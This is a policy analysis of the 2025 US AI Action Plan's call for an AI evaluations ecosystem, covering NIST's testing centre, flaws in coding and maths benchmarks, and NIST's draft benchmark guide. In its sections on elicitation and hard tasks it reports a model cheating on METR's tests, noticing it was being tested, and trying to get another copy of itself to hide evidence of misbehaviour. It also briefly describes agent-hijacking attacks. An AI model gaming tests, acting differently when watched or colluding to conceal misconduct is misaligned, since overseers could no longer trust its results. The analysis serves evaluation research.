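# Building a federal AI evaluations ecosystem under the 2025 US AI Action Plan

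## What the Action Plan asked for, and who was asked

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. President Trump had called for the plan in an executive order during his first days back in office, and its stated aim is American dominance in artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. In slides for an advisory committee in March, NIST (2026) counted more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies in the plan, including over 25 that name NIST.

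In a short section of the plan, "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", the White House made five recommendations on testing AI. Federal agencies should get guidance on testing the AI they use, and government scientists should get better at measuring AI. Evaluators should meet regularly, researchers should have secure places to try systems out, and a consortium of outside organisations should help NIST develop new measures.

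### What an evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a planned procedure for measuring what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, or what happens when people use it. The most familiar tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on many models to compare their scores.

Suppose a benefits office wants a chatbot to answer questions about eligibility. Its staff could write 500 questions with known answers, give them to three models under identical instructions, and mark the replies against the key. A model that gets 430 right scores 86 percent. That score holds for those 500 questions, that wording of the instructions and that marking rule, but it may not hold for the questions that real claimants type in. Much of the research on evaluation is about whether scores carry over in this way.

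AI agents read mail, open files and take other steps on a user's behalf, so an answer key does not help much in evaluating them. Evaluators instead let agents act in a testbed, a controlled digital or physical setting for trying out AI systems under known conditions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing centre, built a digital one to study agent hijacking, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a file or message in the hope that the agent will obey them. According to NIST, CAISI staff built a replica of a Google Workspace suite from scratch and used language models to generate thousands of realistic user files for it.

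CAISI also built a system that searches for attacks automatically and measures how much searching an attacker needs to do to exploit each model. It uses an evolutionary method, which generally means trying many variants and building on the ones that work. NIST concluded from this line of work that security benchmarks often overestimate a model's resistance to an attacker who adapts. A fixed list of known attacks is a bit like the 500 questions, because a model can do well on the list and badly on new attacks.

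### Why a government wants one

The federal government is a large user of AI models built by private companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a portal where people ask about government services in plain language. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that officials expected to add passport renewal and Medicare enrolment later in the year. A wrong answer there can make somebody miss a trip or lose their health cover. Officials can learn very little about that risk from a developer's published scores in mathematics or programming, so somebody has to test the system on the job it will do.

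The White House wrote in the plan that rigorous testing can be a "critical tool" for establishing how dependable AI is, and how well it works, in regulated industries (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies). It added that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. This is a fairly modest idea, because a regulator would not need a new AI statute to consider test results when deciding whether a product meets the rules it already enforces.

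Two other passages help explain why the White House wanted evaluations. In the section on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, it conceded that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. If nobody can work out from the design how a system will behave, testing is the main alternative. In the section on adoption, the White House blamed the slow uptake of AI in sectors such as healthcare partly on distrust and on a lack of clear governance and risk standards. Together, these passages present evaluation largely as a way to give buyers enough confidence to use AI, with little emphasis on restraining developers.

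### The five recommendations

The White House asked NIST, including CAISI, for "guidelines and resources" to help federal agencies conduct "their own evaluations". Agencies would test whether a system suits their "distinct missions and operations" and check compliance with existing law. Each agency would do its own testing, so a tax office and a hospital network that buy the same chatbot should end up running different tests. The recommendation does not require any agency to test.

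**The science of measurement.** The plan names NIST, the Department of Energy (DOE), the National Science Foundation (NSF, which funds university research) "and other Federal science agencies" as joint leaders of this work, but names no coordinator. The work concerns how to make test results meaningful. One problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Another is elicitation, the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance. Too little effort can make a capable model look harmless.

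"Support the development of" this science is broad wording, and NIST lists a lot of work under it: evaluations of generative AI in text, images, video and code; a programme on the risks and impacts of AI after deployment; research on how agents cheat in tests; and the agent-hijacking work. CAISI's predecessor office published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025, six months before the plan came out, so NIST staff had already begun some of the work that NIST lists as aligned with the plan.

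**Regular meetings.** The plan asks CAISI to convene federal agencies and the research community at least twice a year to share what they have learned about building evaluations. This is the only one of the five requests that includes a number. At that rate, there would be two or three meetings by December 2026, about seventeen months after the plan was published. The White House did not define "research community", so it is unclear whether the term includes evaluators who work for AI companies.

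**Testbeds.** The White House asked DOE and NSF to invest in testbeds "for piloting AI systems in secure, real-world settings", with broad teams drawn from many kinds of organisation, in areas such as agriculture, transportation and healthcare delivery. This is the only one of the five evaluation recommendations that names neither NIST nor its parent department. NIST's March list of the plan items it works on likewise leaves it out but includes the other four.

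The stated purpose also differs from that of the hijacking testbed above. Researchers should use these sites to "prototype new AI systems and translate them to the market", which is at least as much product development as measurement. The same site may not suit both, because a team preparing a farm robot for sale wants to fix faults as they appear, while an evaluator wants the system to stay the same from one trial to the next.

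NIST does have a supporting role in a similar-looking proposal elsewhere in the plan. Under "Enable AI Adoption", the White House recommended regulatory sandboxes or AI Centers of Excellence where companies and researchers could quickly deploy and test AI tools if they agreed to share data and results. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would enable these sandboxes or centers, with support from NIST's evaluation work.

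The Action Plan asked the Department of Commerce to convene the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with NIST under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the standard contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. By March 2026 the consortium included more than 290 organisations. The White House wanted its members to develop new measurement science and use it to produce "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". Different organisations should all be able to use the resulting measures, but the plan does not specify which measures should come first.

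Elsewhere in the plan, the White House also asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points, and asked NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. None of the five ecosystem items requires anything of the companies that build the models.

### What kind of instruction this is

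AGORA's editors label the plan "enacted", which could mislead a reader, because Congress did not pass it and the White House listed all five items as "Recommended Policy Actions". The plan's objective is "to articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver", according to its introduction, which is reprinted in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition by staff of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The introduction describes the goals as ones for "near-term execution", but the evaluations section gives no dates beyond how often the meetings should be held. It also has no budget, even for the testbeds it tells agencies to "invest" in, so DOE and NSF would have to pay for those from their appropriations.

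Agencies whose heads answer to the president still have reason to follow White House recommendations. An agency that ignores one may have to explain why, but it breaks no law, and outsiders have no deadline to hold it to.

The Action Plan's instructions to agencies on testing AI were less firm than those in the later executive order that changed the government's term for AI. In that order, the president wrote that agencies "shall" use the new term, set a 60-day deadline for a follow-up proposal, and specified which office would pay to publish the order.

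### CAISI and its three names

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. Its job was to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). On 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the Action Plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The centre remained part of NIST. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

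The Commerce Department gave it six duties:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
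- assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to trigger malicious behaviour;
- coordinate with other agencies, among them the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence community, on evaluation methods and on the evaluations themselves;
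- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

The word "safety" appears in none of the six, but the centre still does much of its earlier work, now described as security. It still tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it chairs a task force on national security testing whose members include the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

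Lutnick made CAISI the main point of contact in government for AI companies that want testing or joint research, and the partner agencies he listed are mostly concerned with defence and intelligence. Civilian agencies, such as a benefits office that needs to check a chatbot, were not obvious customers. Seven weeks later, in the Action Plan, the White House asked NIST and CAISI to help every federal agency evaluate AI for its own purposes. NIST then advertised for outside experts to help deliver the plan. Its *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered federal jobs, guest researcher posts and collaborations with non-profit organisations.

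The latest name came from Trump, who argued in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. On 29 September he signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They need not alter older regulations, contracts or historical documents. The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

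Under the order, "Super Intelligence" for now covers whatever the existing statute, section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, counts as artificial intelligence, although the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* pointed out. So NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November call for comments on a draft, concerns ordinary AI systems and how they change what people can achieve.

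CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The press was using the new name by 12 October. The mandate on NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the June 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI". One small difference is that the page refers only to "NIST staff" and no longer mentions NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the division that runs much of the agency's other AI measurement work.

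The centre's duties are more settled than who directs it. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quoted two former officials who said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director at the time, and the head of NIST was filling in. Critics told AP that the arrangement could politicise the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it prominence and money. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither describes a formal change to the mandate.

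### How to judge the result

Recommendations this loose are easy to claim as fulfilled, so two questions matter for each of the five. The first is whether the responsible agency delivered the item, meaning a final guide rather than a draft open for comment, or an operating programme rather than an announced one. Work that began before July 2025 may be valuable, but it did not start because of the plan. The second is whether the delivered item meets a need that evaluators have named.

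In its March slides, NIST listed its draft guide to automated testing under the recommendation on guidelines for federal agencies, but gave its goal as "guidelines for frontier developers", meaning the companies that build the most capable models. Even if NIST finishes the guide and does it well, the benefits office might still not know which 500 questions to ask.

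## What evaluation researchers say is missing

The benefits office that does not know which 500 questions to ask has plenty of company. Researchers and testers who examined AI evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found faults at nearly every stage, from the choice of questions to the contracts under which outsiders run the tests. Their findings come down to seven needs:

1. Construct validity.
2. Clean test data and correct answer keys: questions that models have not seen in training, and scoring that accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.
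3. Honest uncertainty: a stated margin of error that also covers the testers' own choices.
4. Adequate elicitation, and some way to deal with models that behave differently when they detect a test.
5. Tests long and hard enough for current models.
6. Measurement of real use, not only test scores.
7. Access, independence and funding for outside evaluators.

### 1. Construct validity

Nobody can measure a model's reasoning directly, so test designers pick tasks that stand in for it and hope that the scores reflect it. Social scientists have long used two checks on such tests. Tests of the same ability should rank people, or models, in roughly the same order (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that fair regulation of AI capabilities depends on both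 checks, as does any plan to let a model "file our taxes".

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how benchmark designers handle the problem. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

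Of the 445 papers, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4 percent gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 35.2 percent compared it with other benchmarks on a similar subject. More than a quarter took at least some of their questions from whatever data was easiest to get, which can distort scores in ways that are hard to spot. For example, mathematics exams that ban calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on such an exam does not predict how it will cope with larger numbers.

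The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the two social-science checks to AI benchmarks. They ranked 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they found that "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as benchmarks within each group did. A buyer who sees a reasoning score and a knowledge score may therefore be looking at one ability measured twice. By contrast, safety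 benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often ranked the models quite differently.

In one study's main statistical test, two benchmarks that shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice, resembled each other more (coefficient 0.275) than two that shared a concept (0.138).

BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks, and that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models. An agency that relied on it to check a benefits chatbot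 might learn more about the chatbot's reasoning than about whether it treats claimants fairly.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a concept like refusal may have several parts that need not go together, so weak agreement between safety benchmarks does not prove that they are bad. Their method also does not separate out general ability, which probably raises a strong model's scores on most tests and could explain some of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge. The main patterns still held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

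### 2. Clean test data and correct answer keys

The best-documented failures come from programming. Each problem in SWE-bench starts from a bug or request that programmers dealt with in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes a set of hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers came to quote scores on it as a standard measure of progress.

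In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the hidden tests looked for a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so correct solutions failed.

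The audit covered only problems that a strong model found hard, so its 59.4 percent error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. If none of the 82 could be solved fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent.

The other fault was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's identification number. The problems come from public code that many companies train on, so this could happen without anyone intending to cheat.

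OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks in four programming languages, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that an automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents with a researcher checking their work judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was faulty.

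Yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score about 70 percent, so roughly ten points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. This is partly because some hidden tests were so loose that incomplete fixes could pass. Copying may also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' logs of past changes.

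Secret questions do not guarantee a correct answer key either. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review the figure rose to 42 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. On 12 June the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

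Epoch AI and OpenAI both used AI models to find the faults, and OpenAI considers such checks much easier than they were a short time ago. That should help a federal agency with a small testing staff. But OpenAI's human engineers found more broken tasks than its agents did, so the agency would still need some people who know the subject.

### 3. Honest uncertainty

If two chatbots score 86 and 84 percent on the benefits office's 500 questions, their order could easily reverse on a fresh 500 of the same kind, so the office has little reason to pay more for the leader. Statisticians have standard formulas for this margin of error, but Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16 percent of the papers they reviewed. They raised a related problem with tests graded by people or language models, where a single average hides people's real differences of opinion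 about harm and bias.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, does publish ranges. Its best-known measure, the "50% time horizon", is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes successfully half the time. It does not show how long a model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 11.3 hours, with a range from 5 to 40 hours.

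Ranges like these account for statistical error but not for testers' choices. METR got its estimate of 11.3 hours by counting every attempt to cheat as a failure. Two other ways of handling cheating gave 71 hours and more than 270 hours, both well outside the range of 5 to 40 hours. Readers who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate and its range would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

### 4. Elicitation and test awareness

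Small differences in how testers pose questions can change the results. Desai and colleagues compared some of their model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large collection of benchmark results. HELM's testers showed each model a few worked examples first, and Desai's team showed none. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order. On four benchmarks that required a free-text answer to match the key exactly, the correlation fell to 0.25, probably because models without examples wrote their answers in the wrong format. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format looks less capable than it is. These numbers are rough because only three models appeared in both studies.

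How much effort evaluators should put into getting a model's best performance depends on the purpose of the test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, runs a public dashboard of model scores. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that CAIS tests every model with the same command-line setup instead of each developer's own tools. This makes the comparison fair, which suits an agency choosing between products, but it may understate what a model can do with tools its developer built for it. Someone testing whether a model could help an attacker has to assume that the attacker will use the best setup available.

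METR had more access for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol than most outside evaluators get. OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up the company's own coding tools, the model's raw written reasoning, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safety restrictions. METR saw substantial awareness of the situation and discussion of the test environment in the model's reasoning. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

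METR did not estimate how much this awareness changed its results. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI told METR about them. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse. It would worry more about a future model that looked much cleaner, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents already showed signs of this. In at least one, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks an ordinary test before release cannot settle the question, because the answer lies in a developer's internal systems.

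### 5. Tests long and hard enough for current models

METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol partly because it had too few hard tasks. Its suite has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses a model's successes and failures to work out the task length at which it fails half the time.

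GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task rules out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

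| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the suite can measure reliably |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The top of the last range is more than five years of full-time work. The range is that wide because excluding the attempts that involved cheating left no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

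METR still had to say whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR could not settle the matter with its own suite.

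Longer tasks would solve only part of the problem, because cheating and difficulty are separate. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might help. Without harder tasks, however, even a model that doesn't cheat will eventually pass nearly everything, leaving testers no failures from which to estimate its limit. This has already happened with some benchmarks. Desai and colleagues had to exclude four of their 56 because the best model scored hardly better than the middling one. If pass rates rise as fast as they did on SWE-bench Pro, an agency that builds a test in spring might find by winter that every product on its shortlist passes.

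### 6. Measurement of real use

Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. About 40 percent included artificial tasks, such as answering questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Artificial tasks are easier to control and score, and they can be the right choice for isolating one skill, but they are poor evidence of how a model will perform at a benefits office.

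Tasks taken from real work can become unrealistic when they are turned into tests. OpenAI traced many of the faults in the SWE-bench family to the way programmers write for each other. A bug report usually starts a long exchange in which colleagues ask what was meant, but the test designers removed the exchange and gave the model only the opening message. In its February audit, OpenAI pointed to GDPval, a test in which experts in various occupations write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

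Even the research on validity has a gap in its coverage of conversations. To save computing costs, Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that needed more than one exchange, although people who write to a benefits chatbot usually have a follow-up question.

Testing before launch also cannot cover everything that happens later. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil-liberties group in Washington, asked that agencies test AI systems before and after deployment, to check that the systems suit the job and to catch errors as people use them. By CDT's count, federal agencies reported 2,133 uses of AI in 2024, about three times as many as the year before. CDT worried about money wasted on "snake oil" and about people wrongly losing their benefits, and it cited press reports of a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Researchers can also measure uplift,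 which is how much an AI system changes what people achieve, but that takes trials with people.

### 7. Access, independence and funding

METR opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a warning about its independence. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and because it had seen sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same warning.

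The arrangement seems to have worked in practice. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight", though it called the evaluation an excellent step forward. An outsider without that access could have said more, but would have known much less about the model's reasoning and about the incidents inside OpenAI.

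Funding raises similar questions. OpenAI, whose models are tested on FrontierMath, funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI discloses on the benchmark's page. This doesn't show that anyone distorted a result, and Epoch AI published its correction even though it reflected badly on its own work.

Independent work also takes a lot of computing. The study of 56 benchmarks used about 1,050 hours on high-end Nvidia chips. Desai and colleagues released all their data so that others can check a new benchmark against it with much less computing. The team included several Microsoft researchers, and one of the university authors lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among their funders, so even research on whether benchmarks work is not fully independent of the companies that use them.

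### What policy groups asked for in 2025

The White House invited comments before it wrote the Action Plan. On 14 March 2025 two policy groups sent in requests that cover several of the seven needs.

In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works mainly on national security, recommended that NIST extend its standards for testing capabilities to AI agents that work together, models that deceive or can tell they are in a test, and automated AI research. It also asked for secure computing facilities, classified test environments, and guidance that would encourage independent testing and protect good-faith researchers from legal liability. IAPS wanted a centre inside NIST to do all this, and was open to the government restructuring, moving or replacing the AI Safety Institute to create it. The creation of CAISI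 in June 2025 largely met this request.

CDT put more weight on ordinary harms, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and systems that do not work. It asked NIST for guidance on whether a measurement is valid and reliable, which falls under need 1. It argued that small businesses and other buyers need this guidance most, since they depend on outside expertise to compare products. It also wanted civil-society groups to have a real part in writing the standards, and NIST and testers outside government to get more money.

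In July, the White House addressed a fair amount of what evaluation researchers say is missing, though none of its five evaluation recommendations would give outside testers legal protection or money.

Early reactions were favourable. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, Bullock (2025) listed the evaluations ecosystem among the plan's most promising parts, and added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. IAPS staff worried that Congress had not written CAISI into law, although the plan mentions it 17 times, and said the centre would need adequate resources. They also pointed out that the Defense Department had no testbeds or test guidance specifically for the most advanced models, and they wanted formal channels for outside experts to supplement vendors' tests.

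### Whether to standardise now

IAPS and Bullock both describe the science of evaluation as "still in its infancy", but want the government to proceed. IAPS argues that without better, government-backed methods, officials and companies "will navigate the road ahead in the dark". Bean and colleagues see a "pressing need for shared standards". Agencies are buying AI systems whether or not the science is ready, and an office without guidance will probably rely on whatever score the vendor advertises.

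None of these authors asks the government to wait. The case for waiting comes from what happened to SWE-bench Pro. In February 2026 OpenAI, one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world, recommended the benchmark, and the Center for AI Safety adopted it for its dashboard. By July OpenAI had found about 30 percent of it faulty and retracted its recommendation. A company can do that in a blog post, but if NIST had named the benchmark in a federal guide that spring, agencies might have written it into contracts, and removing it would have meant revising the guide and then the contracts.

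Weak methods can also become standard without government involvement. BBQ accuracy became the usual bias result in model releases even though no agency required it. If government doesn't set standards, such habits stay in place, so waiting also risks locking in a bad test.

I would separate the choice of tests from how people run and report them, because the evidence on running and reporting is much better. Independent experts should check the answer key. Testers should check for contamination, publish a margin of error, and show how the result changes under different scoring rules. Each of these steps would have improved at least one of the cases above, and none ties an agency to a particular benchmark. Bean and colleagues offer a similar checklist and suggest that designers publish their answers and explain any item they skip.

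Rules about method can become outdated too. Counting cheating as failure was a sensible convention until METR tested a model that cheated so much that METR no longer trusted the resulting number. A standard requiring this convention would have made 11.3 hours the official figure. METR instead published three figures, including that one, and explained why it doubted them.

Validity is the hardest requirement to turn into a rule. An agency can follow every instruction about margins of error and still precisely measure the wrong thing. The check that Desai and colleagues use needs results from many models on several comparable benchmarks, and when those benchmarks disagree, it cannot show whether the tests are poor or the concept has several parts. Guidance on validity will have to be looser for some years, and will probably consist of questions for the agency to answer about the purpose of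 its tests.

The risk of an early standard therefore depends a good deal on how quickly its authors can change it. IAPS asked for standards that NIST would keep "updated frequently", which takes expert staff every year, not only for the first edition. In its reaction to the plan, IAPS noted that agencies would have to carry it out after government-wide budget and staff cuts.

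## NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing

On 30 January 2026 CAISI released a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). "Automated" means that software puts the questions to the model and scores the answers, as it could with the benefits office's 500 questions. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. CAISI took comments on the draft until 31 March.

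NIST seems not to have published a final version or a second draft by early December 2026. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies that includes CAISI, issued a best-practice document that still linked to the January draft. In early December, the news list on NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* page showed no newer version, but the list has only three items, so this is weak evidence. NIST can take a long time to finish such guides. It issued a first draft of AI 800-1, on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, in 2024 and a second in 2025, and still listed it as a draft in March 2026.

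AI 800-2 has nine practices in three stages. To see what they would mean for an agency, suppose the benefits office wants a model to sort each new claim into one of four queues: urgent, routine, missing documents or specialist review. It might also want the model to summarise long case files for its caseworkers.

### Defining the objective and choosing a benchmark

NIST wants evaluators to begin by writing down what they are trying to measure and how they will use the result (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The benefits office might measure whether the model sorts claims into the same queues as an experienced caseworker, and use the result to decide whether a clerk needs to check every claim or only one in ten. An office that skips this step will probably pick a well-known test first and work out afterwards what the score means.

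The objective should also state whether the office cares about average or worst-case performance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that NIST lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. Suppose 40 of the office's 500 test claims are urgent. A model that sorts the other 460 correctly and catches 30 of the urgent ones scores 98 percent, but it leaves a quarter of the urgent claimants waiting. If the office decides beforehand that a missed urgent claim is the worst error, it will count those errors separately.

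The evaluator then chooses benchmarks and records what each one measures and whether it measures the target ability directly or by proxy. For sorting claims, a published reading test is a proxy, and a test made from 500 of the office's own closed claims, with the names removed, comes much closer. This record makes it harder to repeat the mistake that Desai and colleagues found with BBQ, where companies report a bias score that mostly tracks reasoning.

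NIST also deals with contamination at this stage. Closed claims from an internal file are unlikely to be in any model's training data, but a public quiz about eligibility rules could well be. However, the answer key for closed claims contains any mistakes the clerks made at the time. The office could ask two experienced caseworkers to re-sort a sample separately, then look closely at the claims on which they disagree.

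### Where a benchmark is the wrong tool

According to Smith, NIST considers automated benchmarks most useful for tasks that are structured, checkable and stable. They work less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve a person.

Sorting claims fits this description fairly well, because there are four queues and a caseworker can check each choice. But the task is stable only until the rules change. If Congress raises an income limit, some answers in the key become wrong, and the office has to relabel those claims before it can reuse the test.

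Summarising case files is a poor fit for benchmark testing. Two good caseworkers would write different summaries of the same file, so there is no single right answer to test the software against. A caseworker also reads the summary before deciding the claim. The claimant therefore depends on the caseworker spotting any missing fact, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. The office could still use a benchmark to check narrow points, such as whether the summary gives the right date for the last medical review. For the rest, it would need caseworkers to grade the summaries and a trial in which they use them.

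Despite these limits, CAISI argues that benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. Many agencies are in this position.

### Running the test

Before running the test, the evaluator has to settle the protocol, which includes the wording of the instructions, how long the model may reason, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets at each question.

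The Princeton researchers list four principles that NIST offers for these choices: comparability between models, external validity (how closely the test resembles real use), cost control, and performance optimisation (getting good results from the model). The principles can conflict. If the office tunes its instructions separately for each product, each performs at its best, but the comparison becomes harder to interpret. A model that reasons for longer may score higher but also cost more. An office that will sort thousands of claims a week should therefore test each model at settings the office is prepared to pay for.

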